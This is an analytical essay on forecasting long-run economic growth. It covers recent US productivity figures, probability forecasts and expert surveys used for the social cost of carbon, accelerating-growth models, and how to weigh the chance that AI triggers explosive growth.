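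Theory suggests that output should return to its old trend line after a financial crisis, because a crisis doesn't destroy skills or knowledge. Fernald and Jones note that this happened after the Great Depression but not in Japan, which fell further behind the United States after 1995. The best reason to think the American trend line became flatter is that TFP growth slowed before the crisis, though the best reason to doubt it is that productivity growth has since picked up.

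### Productivity since 2019

The latest official figures, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), cover output per hour in non-farm business up to the third quarter of 2026:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Output per hour is now about 5 percent higher than if it had continued to grow at 1.5 percent. Productivity growth has risen by 0.8 percentage points, a little over half as much as it did in 1995. Productivity rose 2.2 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau's figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, and GDP per person rose about 2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Both growth rates are close to their long-run averages, so the pick-up has only returned growth to its trend.

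Revisions to productivity growth can be large. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its figures for hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. It also raised its estimate of growth in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2 percent. The Bureau first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and a month later at 4.9 percent. In December it described 4.9 percent as the highest rate since 2020, so it must have lowered the 2025 figure after March.

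A forecaster who estimated trend growth at 1.5 percent at the end of 2019 has since seen growth of 2.3 percent for almost seven years. The updating rule that described economists' estimates in the 1970s and 1990s suggests that this forecaster should now raise the estimate to a little under 2 percent.

### AI, data centres and other causes

Some press reports credit AI for faster productivity growth. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But AI is less likely to have started the wider pick-up, which Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates to the beginning of 2023, with growth of 2.7 percent a year from then until late 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, too late to have had much effect on national output by the start of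 2023. AI could still have contributed more in later years.

The most detailed breakdown comes from *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025), a report by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. It puts growth at about 2 percent a year over the previous five years, up from about 1.5 percent before the pandemic. Technology and related industries, such as scientific research, engineering and consulting, contributed 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of the acceleration. The bank considers it "probably premature" to credit AI with all of it, but thinks AI explains at least part of the gains in the technology industry, where output kept growing very fast while hiring slowed sharply. The report gives no separate figure for AI.

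The 0.3 to 0.4 points include gains unrelated to AI in those industries and leave out gains from AI elsewhere, so they don't measure AI's effect. Syverson compared industries and found only a weak link between AI adoption and faster productivity growth.

Investment in data centres would raise productivity mainly by giving the economy more capital for each hour worked. But Goldman Sachs attributes most of the acceleration to TFP, which suggests that data centres were not the main cause, at least up to 2025. Building them can also lift GDP, but that boost ends when spending on new centres stops growing.

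The most recent data are consistent with a larger role for AI. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, non-farm businesses produced 2.6 percent more with only 0.2 percent more hours of work, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Both changes would be expected if machines were taking over tasks from people. But the figures could look much the same if firms had hired too many workers after the pandemic and then let staff numbers fall gradually, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

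## Probability forecasts of growth over the next century

The data can't yet show whether the American trend line has become flatter, so a forecast for 2100 should come with a prediction interval, a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability. Most such intervals for growth over a century or more come from climate economics, where officials needed them for a specific calculation.

### Why carbon policy needs century-long forecasts

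The social cost of carbon is the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies used it for more than a decade when they wrote rules on cars and power plants. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that the calculation has to cover the next 200 to 300 years.

Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, explain how growth affects the result. A larger economy usually emits more and has more to lose. Growth also changes the discount rate, which converts future damage into today's money. A common formula is

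discount rate = impatience + η × growth rate

where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 0.2 percent and η is 1.2. With growth of 2 percent a year the discount rate is 2.6 percent, and a dollar of damage in 100 years counts as 8 cents today. With growth of 0.5 percent the discount rate is 0.8 percent, and the same dollar counts as 45 cents. So even a small chance of near-stagnation can raise the estimated cost noticeably, and a single best guess about growth leaves it out.

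The US government's interim estimate of the social cost of carbon in 2021 was $51 a ton. It used five scenarios for growth, population and emissions, and treated them as equally likely, although the modellers who designed them had not assigned probabilities. For the years after 2100, officials assumed that growth would fall in a straight line to zero by 2300. *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a report by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had already recommended replacing this method with probability distributions based on both historical statistics and expert judgement.

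### A statistical model of 113 countries

Müller and colleagues built the most detailed statistical model for making probability forecasts of growth over the next century. Their data cover GDP per person from 1900 to 2017 in 113 countries, which produce 96 percent of world output.

The first step removes recessions and other movements that last less than about 15 years. For each country, the method fits a straight line and a set of slow waves to the logarithm of GDP per person and discards everything else, which reduces a full record of 118 annual figures to 17 numbers.

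The model then splits what remains into two parts:

log y(i, t) = f(t) + c(i, t)

Here f is a growth factor common to all countries, and c is the gap between country i and that factor. Up to 2017, f closely follows the average of the OECD countries, so it stands for the frontier. It grows according to

f(t) = f(t − 1) + m(t) + noise(t)

m(t) = μ + ρ × (m(t − 1) − μ) + shift(t)

In this model, the underlying growth rate m changes over time. If it were constant, the model would be a random walk with drift. m can stay above or below its long-run average μ for decades, but it eventually returns because ρ is slightly less than 1. With ρ at 0.993, half of any departure fades after 100 years.

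The gaps between countries close even more slowly. The median estimate of the time it takes for half of a gap to close is 233 years, and 413 years for the United States. The model also allows for groups of countries that move together, such as the former Soviet bloc or the fast-growing economies of East Asia, and identifies these groups from the data rather than by geography.

Linking the countries prevents some absurd forecasts. When Müller and colleagues forecast each country from its own history alone, they projected that South Korea's GDP per person would be more than six times America's after 100 years. This is the same mistake as extrapolating Japan's growth from 1970. In the linked model, a country that is catching up slows down as it approaches the others.

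The median forecast for the common factor is growth of 1.9 percent a year over the next century, close to the old trend. The table gives the intervals for the United States. Each interval has a two-in-three chance of containing the outcome, which leaves about a one-in-six chance on either side. The last two columns apply these growth rates to 2025 GDP per person of $69,750, in 2017 dollars.

| Horizon | Growth per year | Multiple of today's GDP per person | GDP per person |
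|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.6–2.7% | 1.3–3.8 | $94,000–$264,000 |
| 100 years | 0.7–2.6% | 2–13 | $140,000–$908,000 |

The range for the growth rate is slightly narrower over 100 years than over 50, because good and bad decades have more time to average out, but compounding still makes the range for GDP per person much wider. US GDP per person would double once in a century at the low end of the 100-year interval and almost four times at the high end.

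These intervals also allow for a fair amount of change. The model gives about a one-in-six chance that growth will average more than 2.6 percent over a century, a higher rate than in any of the long periods in Jones's table for the United States.

### How much the growth rate drifts

The interval is this wide largely because the underlying growth rate m can drift, and the data contain almost no information about how far. Müller and colleagues had to begin with a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before looking at the data. They assumed that the standard deviation of m over long periods was between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, with an average of about 1.05. Adding 118 years of data from 113 countries hardly changed these probabilities, and it did not change their assumption that half of a departure fades in 50 to 150 years.

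Data from more countries doesn't help much here, because there is only one common factor. If a typical departure from average growth lasts about a century, 118 years of data contain roughly one. At every date in the record, a constant rate of 1.9 percent lies inside the model's two-thirds range for m, so the history is compatible with no drift, though it is also compatible with quite large drift.

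Müller and colleagues say that their prior seems reasonable to them but that others might choose a different one. They also show how the 100-year forecast of the common factor changes when they scale the prior up or down. The last column follows from their growth rates.

| Assumed drift | Median | Two-thirds interval | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 1.97% | 1.34–2.64% | 3.8–14 |
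| Baseline | 1.87% | 0.92–2.72% | 2.5–15 |
| 1.5 times as large | 1.75% | 0.53–2.88% | 1.7–17 |

Larger drift moves the lower end of the interval much more than the upper end. It widens the interval in both directions, but it also lowers the median, because the model then gives more weight to the OECD countries' slow growth since the early 1990s when estimating the present rate.

For comparison, the formula used earlier for the 1929 forecast gives the interval without any drift. The model's median estimate for the size of yearly shocks is 3.3 percentage points, so with 118 years of data the error after 100 years has a standard deviation of

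3.3 × √(100 + 100²/118) ≈ 45 log points

or 0.45 percentage points of growth a year. The two-thirds interval is then about 1.4 to 2.3 percent, roughly half as wide as the baseline, and the multiple after 100 years is between 4 and 10. The other half of the width comes from an assumption that nobody can check with growth statistics from this period.

Other choices change the interval less. Using only data from 1950 onward gives an interval of 0.86 to 2.75 percent, and including movements as short as ten years gives 0.97 to 2.81 percent.

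### Back-tests and early scores

Müller and colleagues tested the model by re-estimating it with data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what happened over the next 20 to 40 years. In all six comparisons for the common factor, actual growth fell between the 20th and the 41st percentile of the forecast. None of the misses was large, but growth was below the median forecast every time, which fits other evidence that trend forecasts made after the post-war boom were too optimistic. Because the periods overlap so much, the six comparisons provide little more information than one or two would.

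The forecasts of the gaps between countries are easier to test because there are 113 of them. If the probabilities were right, a quarter of the outcomes would fall in the lowest quarter of the forecast distribution. For the forecast made in 1977, the share was 57 percent after 20 years and 46 percent after 40, so the model was too optimistic about how well most countries would keep up with the frontier. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did much better.

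Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six simpler methods, including an earlier one by Müller and Watson. They used records that mostly go back to the 1870s, with 17 countries for GDP per person. Starting with the data up to 1918, they forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. They did the same for inflation, population growth and other series. An interval meant to contain 68 percent of outcomes should do so about 68 percent of the time. For the steadier series, which include growth in GDP per person, one of the simplest methods gave these results:

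| Years ahead | Share of outcomes inside the 68% interval, middle half of cases |
|---|---|
| 10 | 61–80% |
| 25 | 53–78% |

None of the six methods was well calibrated at 50 years. In an earlier version of the paper, which reports GDP growth separately, several methods came close to 68 percent for the median country, but results varied widely between countries. That is better than one might expect from forecasts that begin just before the Depression and the Second World War. But the years from 1919 to 2020 contain only two 50-year periods that don't overlap, so 50-year intervals can barely be tested, and 100-year intervals can't be tested at all.

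Recent American growth has been close to the median of the real forecasts, but a few years are far too short to test them. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022), the published version of the model, still describes the uncertainty over 100 years as very wide. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) surveys other projections and finds general agreement that growth in world GDP per person will keep slowing in the coming decades. Most of those projections are therefore below a plain extrapolation of the recent past.

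### Asking economists for probabilities

Experts can allow for a technology or a disaster that hasn't happened yet, which growth statistics can't include. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus therefore surveyed economists about growth in GDP per person up to 2100 and published the results in 2018. They asked for percentiles instead of a best guess. An economist's 90th percentile, for example, is the rate he or she thinks growth has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The questions covered the world as a whole and several parts of it, such as the United States, China and low-income countries.

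Their combined estimate for world growth over 2010–2100 has a median of 2.1 percent a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution follows a normal curve, there is an 80 percent chance that growth will average between 0.7 and 3.5 percent a year, which would make the world 2 to 22 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010. Rennert and colleagues note that this range is wider than the one in the scenarios climate researchers commonly use.

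The combined figures hide large disagreements. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) reports interim results for the first eleven economists, with a normal curve fitted to each one's answers:

| Economist | Average growth | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60% | 2.16 |
| 2 | 2.50% | 0.77 |
| 3 | 2.58% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2.34% | 0.17 |
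| 5 | 1.50% | 0.77 |
| 6 | 2.18% | 2.09 |
| 7 | 1.98% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 2.26% | 1.78 |
| 9 | 4.30% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.70% | 1.16 |
| 11 | 2.40% | 1.54 |
| Combined | 2.29% | 1.15 |

Economist 4 was 80 percent sure that world growth would average between 2.1 and 2.6 percent over ninety years, which seems far too confident given how much thirty-year averages have varied. Economist 9 expected the world to become about 44 times as rich. Economist 1's answers allow for a substantial chance that the world gets poorer.

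Christensen and his co-authors also compared the survey with the earlier method by Müller and Watson, which looks at slow movements in a single series. The National Academies applied that method to the same period, 2010–2100, using two sets of data:

| Basis of the forecast | Median | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen's survey | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| World growth, 1950–2010 | 2.2% | 1.0 |
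| Growth in 25 countries, 1870–2009 | 1.5% | 1.0 |

The survey agrees very closely with the forecast based on world data since 1950. This is only partly independent confirmation, because the economists received charts of historical growth with the questions. The forecasts depend more on which data are used than on whether they come from economists or statistical methods. The 25 countries' records include two world wars and the Depression, while the world series begins with the post-war boom. At the two medians, GDP per person would rise about 4-fold or 7-fold by 2100.

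### The Resources for the Future survey

Resources for the Future, the institute behind the 1963 forecasts, later led a project to carry out the National Academies' recommendation. In 2019 and 2020 its researchers interviewed ten economists, for about two hours each, about growth in the OECD countries. The panel included Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones, who devised the 1929 exercise. Each economist gave 1st, 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles for GDP per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300.

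Nine of them also answered eleven test questions whose answers the researchers already knew. If an economist's probabilities are accurate, about 5 percent of the true answers should lie below the economist's 5th percentile, about 45 percent between the 5th and the 50th, and so on. According to the appendix by Rennert and colleagues, six of the nine passed the usual statistical threshold, compared with about a quarter of experts in earlier studies of this kind. The researchers weighted those six by the accuracy and precision of their answers and gave the other three no weight. An alternative version weighted everyone equally.

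That is a sensible safeguard against overconfidence, but it is a weak test of foresight because there are only eleven questions, and economists who recognize the limits of their knowledge about present-day facts may not do so when forecasting the year 2300.

Most of the panel expected slower growth than in the past 100 years. They most often named climate change as a possible cause of low growth, followed by war, natural catastrophes and global health crises. The most common possible cause they gave for high growth was rapid technological progress. Their combined 1st and 99th percentiles for average growth over the period to 2300 were −0.6 and 4.4 percent a year. The researchers excluded one economist's percentiles because that economist had allowed for events that would end civilisation, which were outside the scope of the survey.

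The economists had not made forecasts for individual countries, so the researchers used the economists' answers to adjust the model by Müller and colleagues. That model supplied 2,000 possible paths for every country up to 2300, all equally likely at first. The researchers then changed the probability of each path until the percentiles of the OECD average matched a set of targets. The targets came entirely from the model for 2030 and entirely from the economists for 2200 and later. In between, the economists' weight rose gradually, reaching 41 percent for 2100. The adjustment lowered the median and narrowed the range.

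Before doing this, the researchers also cut off the most extreme paths. In a few, a country grew more than 5 percent a year until 2300. At 5 percent, GDP per person would rise more than 800,000-fold, which implies a world average of over $10 billion. At the other extreme, a fall of 1 percent a year would leave people more than 90 percent poorer. The researchers concluded that such paths came from the mathematical form of the model, not from the data.

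Their limits on growth depend on the length of the period. For periods of up to 150 years, they looked up the fastest and slowest growth any country had recorded over that many years. Over 50 years, the records are 7.0 percent a year in Equatorial Guinea from 1958 to 2008, mostly because of oil, and −2.4 percent in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1954 to 2004. They also took limits of 5.1 and −0.88 percent from the extremes of the economists' combined answers, and applied whichever limit was looser. The limits changed less than 1 percent of the values at each end.

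The researchers combined the growth paths with similar forecasts of population and emissions to estimate the social cost of carbon. The low-growth paths added substantially to the estimate, as expected from the discounting formula. The Environmental Protection Agency used these projections in 2023, when it raised its central estimate to $190 a ton.

The upper tail hardly matters for this purpose. If growth averaged 10 percent a year, the discount rate in the earlier example would be over 12 percent, and a dollar of damage in 100 years would count for about a thousandth of a cent today. So the researchers had good reason to study stagnation rather than very fast growth.

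### What the forecasts imply about growth above 5 or 10 percent

The table gives the upper percentiles of average annual growth for the forecasts that report them or allow them to be calculated simply. The percentiles for Christensen's survey assume a normal distribution.

| Forecast | Period | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, 25 countries since 1870 | 2010–2100 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
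| Statistical, world since 1950 | 2010–2100 | 3.6% | 4.95% |
| Christensen's survey | 2010–2100 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Resources for the Future survey | 2020–2300 | not given | 4.4% |

Taken literally, these forecasts imply a chance of about 1 percent or less that growth will exceed 5 percent, and practically no chance that it will exceed 10 percent. But they are forecasts of average growth over very long periods, which could include a shorter boom. If growth were 10 percent a year for 20 years and 2 percent for the other 70, it would average about 3.7 percent over the 90 years. That is near the 99th percentile of the first forecast but only a little above the 95th percentile of the second.

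Averages up to 2300 are even less informative about the next few decades. Growth of 4.4 percent for 280 years would multiply GDP per person by more than 170,000. An economist could rule that out on physical grounds and still expect a large acceleration soon. For example, 30 years of growth at 10 percent followed by 250 years at 1.5 percent would average only 2.4 percent.

The way researchers combine expert opinions also affects the tail. The Modeling Uncertainty Project averaged the economists' percentiles and fitted a single normal curve, which gives a 0.9 percent probability that world growth will exceed 5 percent. Calculating that probability from each economist's own curve and averaging the eleven results gives 4.7 percent, more than half of which comes from economist 9. Averaging probabilities preserves the chance that a lone dissenter is right, while averaging percentiles only shifts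 the whole curve slightly toward the dissenter's view. Resources for the Future averaged probabilities, but it also weighted experts by accuracy, which could still remove a dissenter.

The two calculations put the probability of growth above 10 percent at about one in 100 billion and one in 100,000. I don't take either number seriously, because nobody in that survey gave a percentile above the 90th, and any probability beyond that point depends on the shape of the curve.

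The statistical model has a similar problem. Its underlying growth rate follows a bell-shaped distribution around a long-run average of about 1.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points by the median estimate. A rate of 10 percent is about seven standard deviations above the average, and would still be four above it at the largest drift the prior allows. No plausible amount of data from 1900 to 2017 could have changed this result much, because the prior gave no probability to larger drift.

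The model's treatment of fast-growing countries has the same effect. When South Korea or China grows at 7 percent, the model counts most of that growth as the country closing its gap with the frontier. This is reasonable for catch-up growth, but it leaves the OECD average as the only evidence about growth at the frontier. Average OECD growth never exceeded 3 percent over any of the thirty-year periods that Müller and colleagues report. The data also start in 1900, so they leave out the earlier acceleration from near-zero growth.

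The Resources for the Future version rules out double-digit growth more directly. Growth of 10 percent a year for 50 years would raise GDP per person 117-fold, but the limit based on Equatorial Guinea allows no more than about a 29-fold rise. Adjusting for the economists' answers couldn't restore such a path, because the adjustment only changes the probabilities of paths the model had already produced.

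The experts could at least consider new technologies, so their answers are better evidence against very fast growth than the tails of the model's distribution are. However, they answered in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Newer surveys such as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) include direct questions about AI.

These distributions are therefore most useful as forecasts of growth in a world where the process behind the past century continues. To use them in an argument about AI, one has to add a separate probability that the process changes. Suppose someone puts that at 10 percent for this century and thinks that average growth would then have an even chance of exceeding 5 percent. If the chance is otherwise 1 percent, the total is

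0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

or 6 percent. Five of those six points come from the first term, and neither of its two numbers can be estimated from growth data since 1900.

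## The longer past: how strong a prior 150 years provide

Growth data from before 1900 look nothing like a straight line. Jones gives averages for western Europe and the United States together. The last column combines growth in GDP per person with population growth.

| Period | GDP per person, growth per year | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03% | 0.01% | −0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.29% |
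| 1500–1820 | 0.15% | 0.28% | 0.43% |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24% | 1.01% | 2.26% |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94% | 0.76% | 2.71% |

Trend extrapolation would have failed badly at both of the last two changes in the growth rate. Extending the 1500–1820 rate from 1820 gives GDP per person of about $1,400 in 1900 (in 1990 dollars), but the actual figure was $3,350. Extending the 1820–1900 rate from the actual 1900 figure gives $12,400 in 2006, but GDP per person reached $26,200.

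The rival extrapolation is that the growth rate keeps rising. Several economists have fitted models with rising growth rates to thousands of years of data, and most of these models predict growth far above 10 percent a year at some point this century.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation for the acceleration comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It combines two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that anyone can use an invention, so technology improves faster when there are more people:

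growth rate of technology = g × population

The second comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person falls back to its old level. Population therefore grows in proportion to technology, and putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of population = c × population

where c is a constant. Twice as many people means that population grows twice as fast.

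Kremer tested this on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population growth was about 0.5 percentage points faster for each additional billion people, and the fitted line put growth at almost exactly zero when population was zero, as the model requires. Population grew by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600, and 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s.

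A second test compares regions that were isolated from each other, so it doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the ranking by technology matched the ranking by land area exactly, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out. An exact match would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia, for example, probably had better plants and animals to domesticate.

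### Why this kind of growth explodes

The more general equation lets growth depend on the size of the economy to some power:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here Y is total output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is 0, growth is a constant percentage. If B is above 0, output reaches infinity on a definite date. To see why, look at Y^(−B), which gets smaller as Y gets larger. Under this equation it falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. A positive number that keeps falling by a fixed amount reaches zero in finite time, and Y^(−B) can be zero only if Y is infinite. The time left is

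years until infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

With growth starting at 3 percent and B of 0.55, output would become infinite in 61 years. The first doubling would take 19 years, the next 13, then 9, then 6, with each later doubling shorter still. At a constant 3 percent, every doubling would take 23 years.

No real economy can do this, so the equation has to fail before that date. It could still be a useful guide for some time before it fails, and three versions are now old enough to compare with what happened.

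### Three accelerating forecasts scored

The first predicted date passed last month. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to 24 estimates of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The biologist Joel Cohen points out in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never believed the date and expected some limit to intervene.

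The curve matched actual population for about thirty years, until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026) in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. On a curve with B of 1, population is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve reaches infinity. Starting from Kremer's figure of 3.02 billion for 1960, that gives 5.5 billion for 1990, and Kremer's table has 5.33 billion. But the curve also implies growth of 2.7 percent a year by 1990, while actual growth had already slipped to 1.8 percent in the 1980s. The forecast of population size therefore still looked accurate years after growth had stopped accelerating.

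Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced the smooth acceleration with a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. His preferred model of world output has three:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

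If the next growth mode speeds growth up about as much as the last ones did, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson's estimates of when this might start include 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he made them, and several dates between 2067 and 2120. These forecasts are based on two or three transitions, so they are closer to analogies than to statistical estimates.

The model's forecast for the industrial mode is easier to check. It implied that growth would speed up towards almost 12 percent a year, a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson put the actual doubling time at roughly 15 years when he wrote, but world output took 19 years to double after 2000. A simpler version, with four modes that add together, was much more accurate in a back-test. Using only data up to 1900, it forecast a 35-fold rise in world output over the twentieth century, while his preferred version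 forecast a 22-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold.

Roodman (2020) provides the most careful statistical analysis, in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He takes the equation for explosive growth, adds random shocks that feed into later growth, and fits it to gross world product since 10,000 BC. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median date for infinite output is 2047, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

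Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated economy collapses instead.

The median date for the explosion also moved from 2031 to 2047 when the data was extended from 2000 to 2019, because growth was slower than the model implied. Ignoring shocks, the model's formula for the time left requires growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 for an explosion 28 years later, but world output had grown by only 3.7 percent a year since 2000. Roodman reports that actual growth has fallen further short of the model's predictions in every decade since 1960.

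The model works worst for GDP per person, the measure behind the 2 percent trend. When Roodman fits it to GDP per person in France, his stand-in for the frontier, the median simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

### One long trend or one revolution

The ancient data are very weak. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Raising Kremer's figure for the year 1 by 50 percent would erase the acceleration in population growth, which would then average 0.042 percent a year before that date and 0.034 percent a year from then until 1500.

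Estimates of ancient income are worse. Roodman assumes $400 per person in 10,000 BC and fills most of the gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, his series shows income falling slightly after the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose. To check whether errors in the ancient totals matter, he scaled them up or down by large amounts, which moved the explosion only to 2043 or 2050. But this shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it is a poor test of how much errors in a single century matter.

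Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this was part of a longer acceleration. A single transition fits the data at least as well. Roodman's own results give this some support, because his model assigned a low probability to output growing as fast as it did in the nineteenth century.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted most of the criticism of the data but not the conclusion. He argued that growth rose over several centuries after 1500, which fits a sudden jump poorly, and that a model with several separate growth rates has more parameters to adjust. Roodman added in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, while any value above 0 leads to an explosion. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in bursts, but noted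 that this doesn't make another burst unlikely.

Garfinkel's criticism greatly weakens the case for any particular date, because there is no curve to extend if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off. But the Industrial Revolution is still an example of frontier growth rising about eightfold, from 0.15 to 1.24 percent a year, after centuries without a similar rise.

### Falling birth rates

If size speeds up growth, why did growth at the frontier stay near 2 percent through the twentieth century while the economy became many times larger? Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the usual answer, which is that higher output stopped producing more people. Before about 1880, the process was a loop:

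more ideas → more output → more people → more ideas

After that, families in rich countries had fewer children as they became better off. More output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population, which broke the loop. Kremer's fuller model already included this change, because population growth in it rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones, so population never becomes infinite.

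On this account, the steady growth since 1900 is compatible with the older acceleration, because the loop that the models assume no longer exists. The account also implies that extending the models' curves to 2047 is justified only if something restores the loop.

It is plausible that falling birth rates ended the acceleration, but economists developed this explanation knowing what had happened. Davidson notes that ideas may instead have started getting harder to find at a faster rate in the twentieth century. He thinks this is less likely, because standard growth models imply that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output. If falling birth rates were the cause, machines that can do the work of people might restart the acceleration, but extra workers of any kind would help less if the cause was a growing difficulty in finding ideas.

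### Which past to count

Davidson argues that about 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out another acceleration. Growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Each time, someone who dismissed faster growth because it lay outside the observed range would have been wrong. He says that without a good theory of why growth rose, we shouldn't assume it can't rise again.

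That forecaster would also have been right in almost all other decades for thousands of years. A rule that fails only at rare, enormous changes works very well for a ten-year forecast but is risky for a hundred-year one. Davidson similarly gives recent data more weight for the near future and the longer record more weight for the more distant future.

There are good reasons to go further and rely mainly on the frontier economies' record since about 1870. The data are far better, and they measure GDP per person, whereas most of the growth in ancient output was population growth. These economies had also already gone through the fall in birth rates. Finally, the 2 percent trend has forecast better than the accelerating models. It has missed by tens of percent over several decades, while they predicted a speed-up after 1960 that never came.

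These points are strong if the next century resembles the last one. They don't help to decide whether it will, which is the question that led people to look at older data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which record deserves more weight, a difficulty statisticians call the reference-class problem. The economists in Christensen's survey saw growth rates only for 1900–2000, so their answers partly reflect the survey's choice of reference class.

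### An illustrative prior

A simple calculation shows how much this choice matters. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened. If it occurred k times in n periods, the chance that it occurs in the next period is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every possible frequency of breaks was equally likely before we saw any data, and that all periods are alike. After fifteen decades without a lasting upward break in American growth, it gives a probability of 1/17, or about 6 percent, for a break in the next decade. The table repeats the calculation with other choices, and all of these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

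| What we count | Upward breaks | Chance in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| 15 decades | 0 | 5.9% |
| The same period as 150 single years | 0 | 6.2% |
| The same period as three half-centuries | 0 | 4.8% |
| 15 decades, counting the faster growth after 1929 | 1 | 11.8% |
| 52 decades since 1500, counting the Industrial Revolution | 1 | 3.7% |
| About 1,200 decades since 10,000 BC, counting farming and industry | 2 | 0.2% |
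| About 26 doublings of world output since 2 million BC | 2 | 6% |

The unit of time makes little difference to the estimate, but the definition of a break and the period counted change it by a factor of almost fifty. If we count decades, going further back lowers the estimate, because hardly anything changed in nearly all of them. In the last row, we instead count doublings of output, using Hanson's figures. This gives an 11 percent chance of a break per doubling, or about 6 percent per decade if a doubling takes 19 years. Counting this way assumes that breaks become more likely as the economy grows, which is close to what Kremer's model implies.

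The 6 percent also depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption, which puts the chance of a break at 50 percent before any data. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, starts with more weight on breaks being very rare or very frequent, and gives 3 percent.

Fifteen quiet decades imply a 32 percent chance of at least one upward break in the 75 years to 2100, compared with 6 percent for the next decade. But most such breaks might be small. The one after 1929 added only about half a percentage point to annual growth, while going from 2 to 10 percent would add eight points. If one break in five were that large, the chance of one in the next decade would be about 1 percent.

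### A prior that depends on the machines

All these calculations assume that growth in the next decade will come from the same process as past growth. Most forecasts of explosive growth from AI instead say that growth would rise *if* machines could replace most human labour. The probability of that case has to be estimated separately, as in the calculation at the end of the previous section.

People did most of the work in all fifteen decades, so those decades are good evidence that growth will stay near or below its trend as long as that remains true. There are no past cases of an economy in which machines do most of the work, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, which is just its starting assumption.

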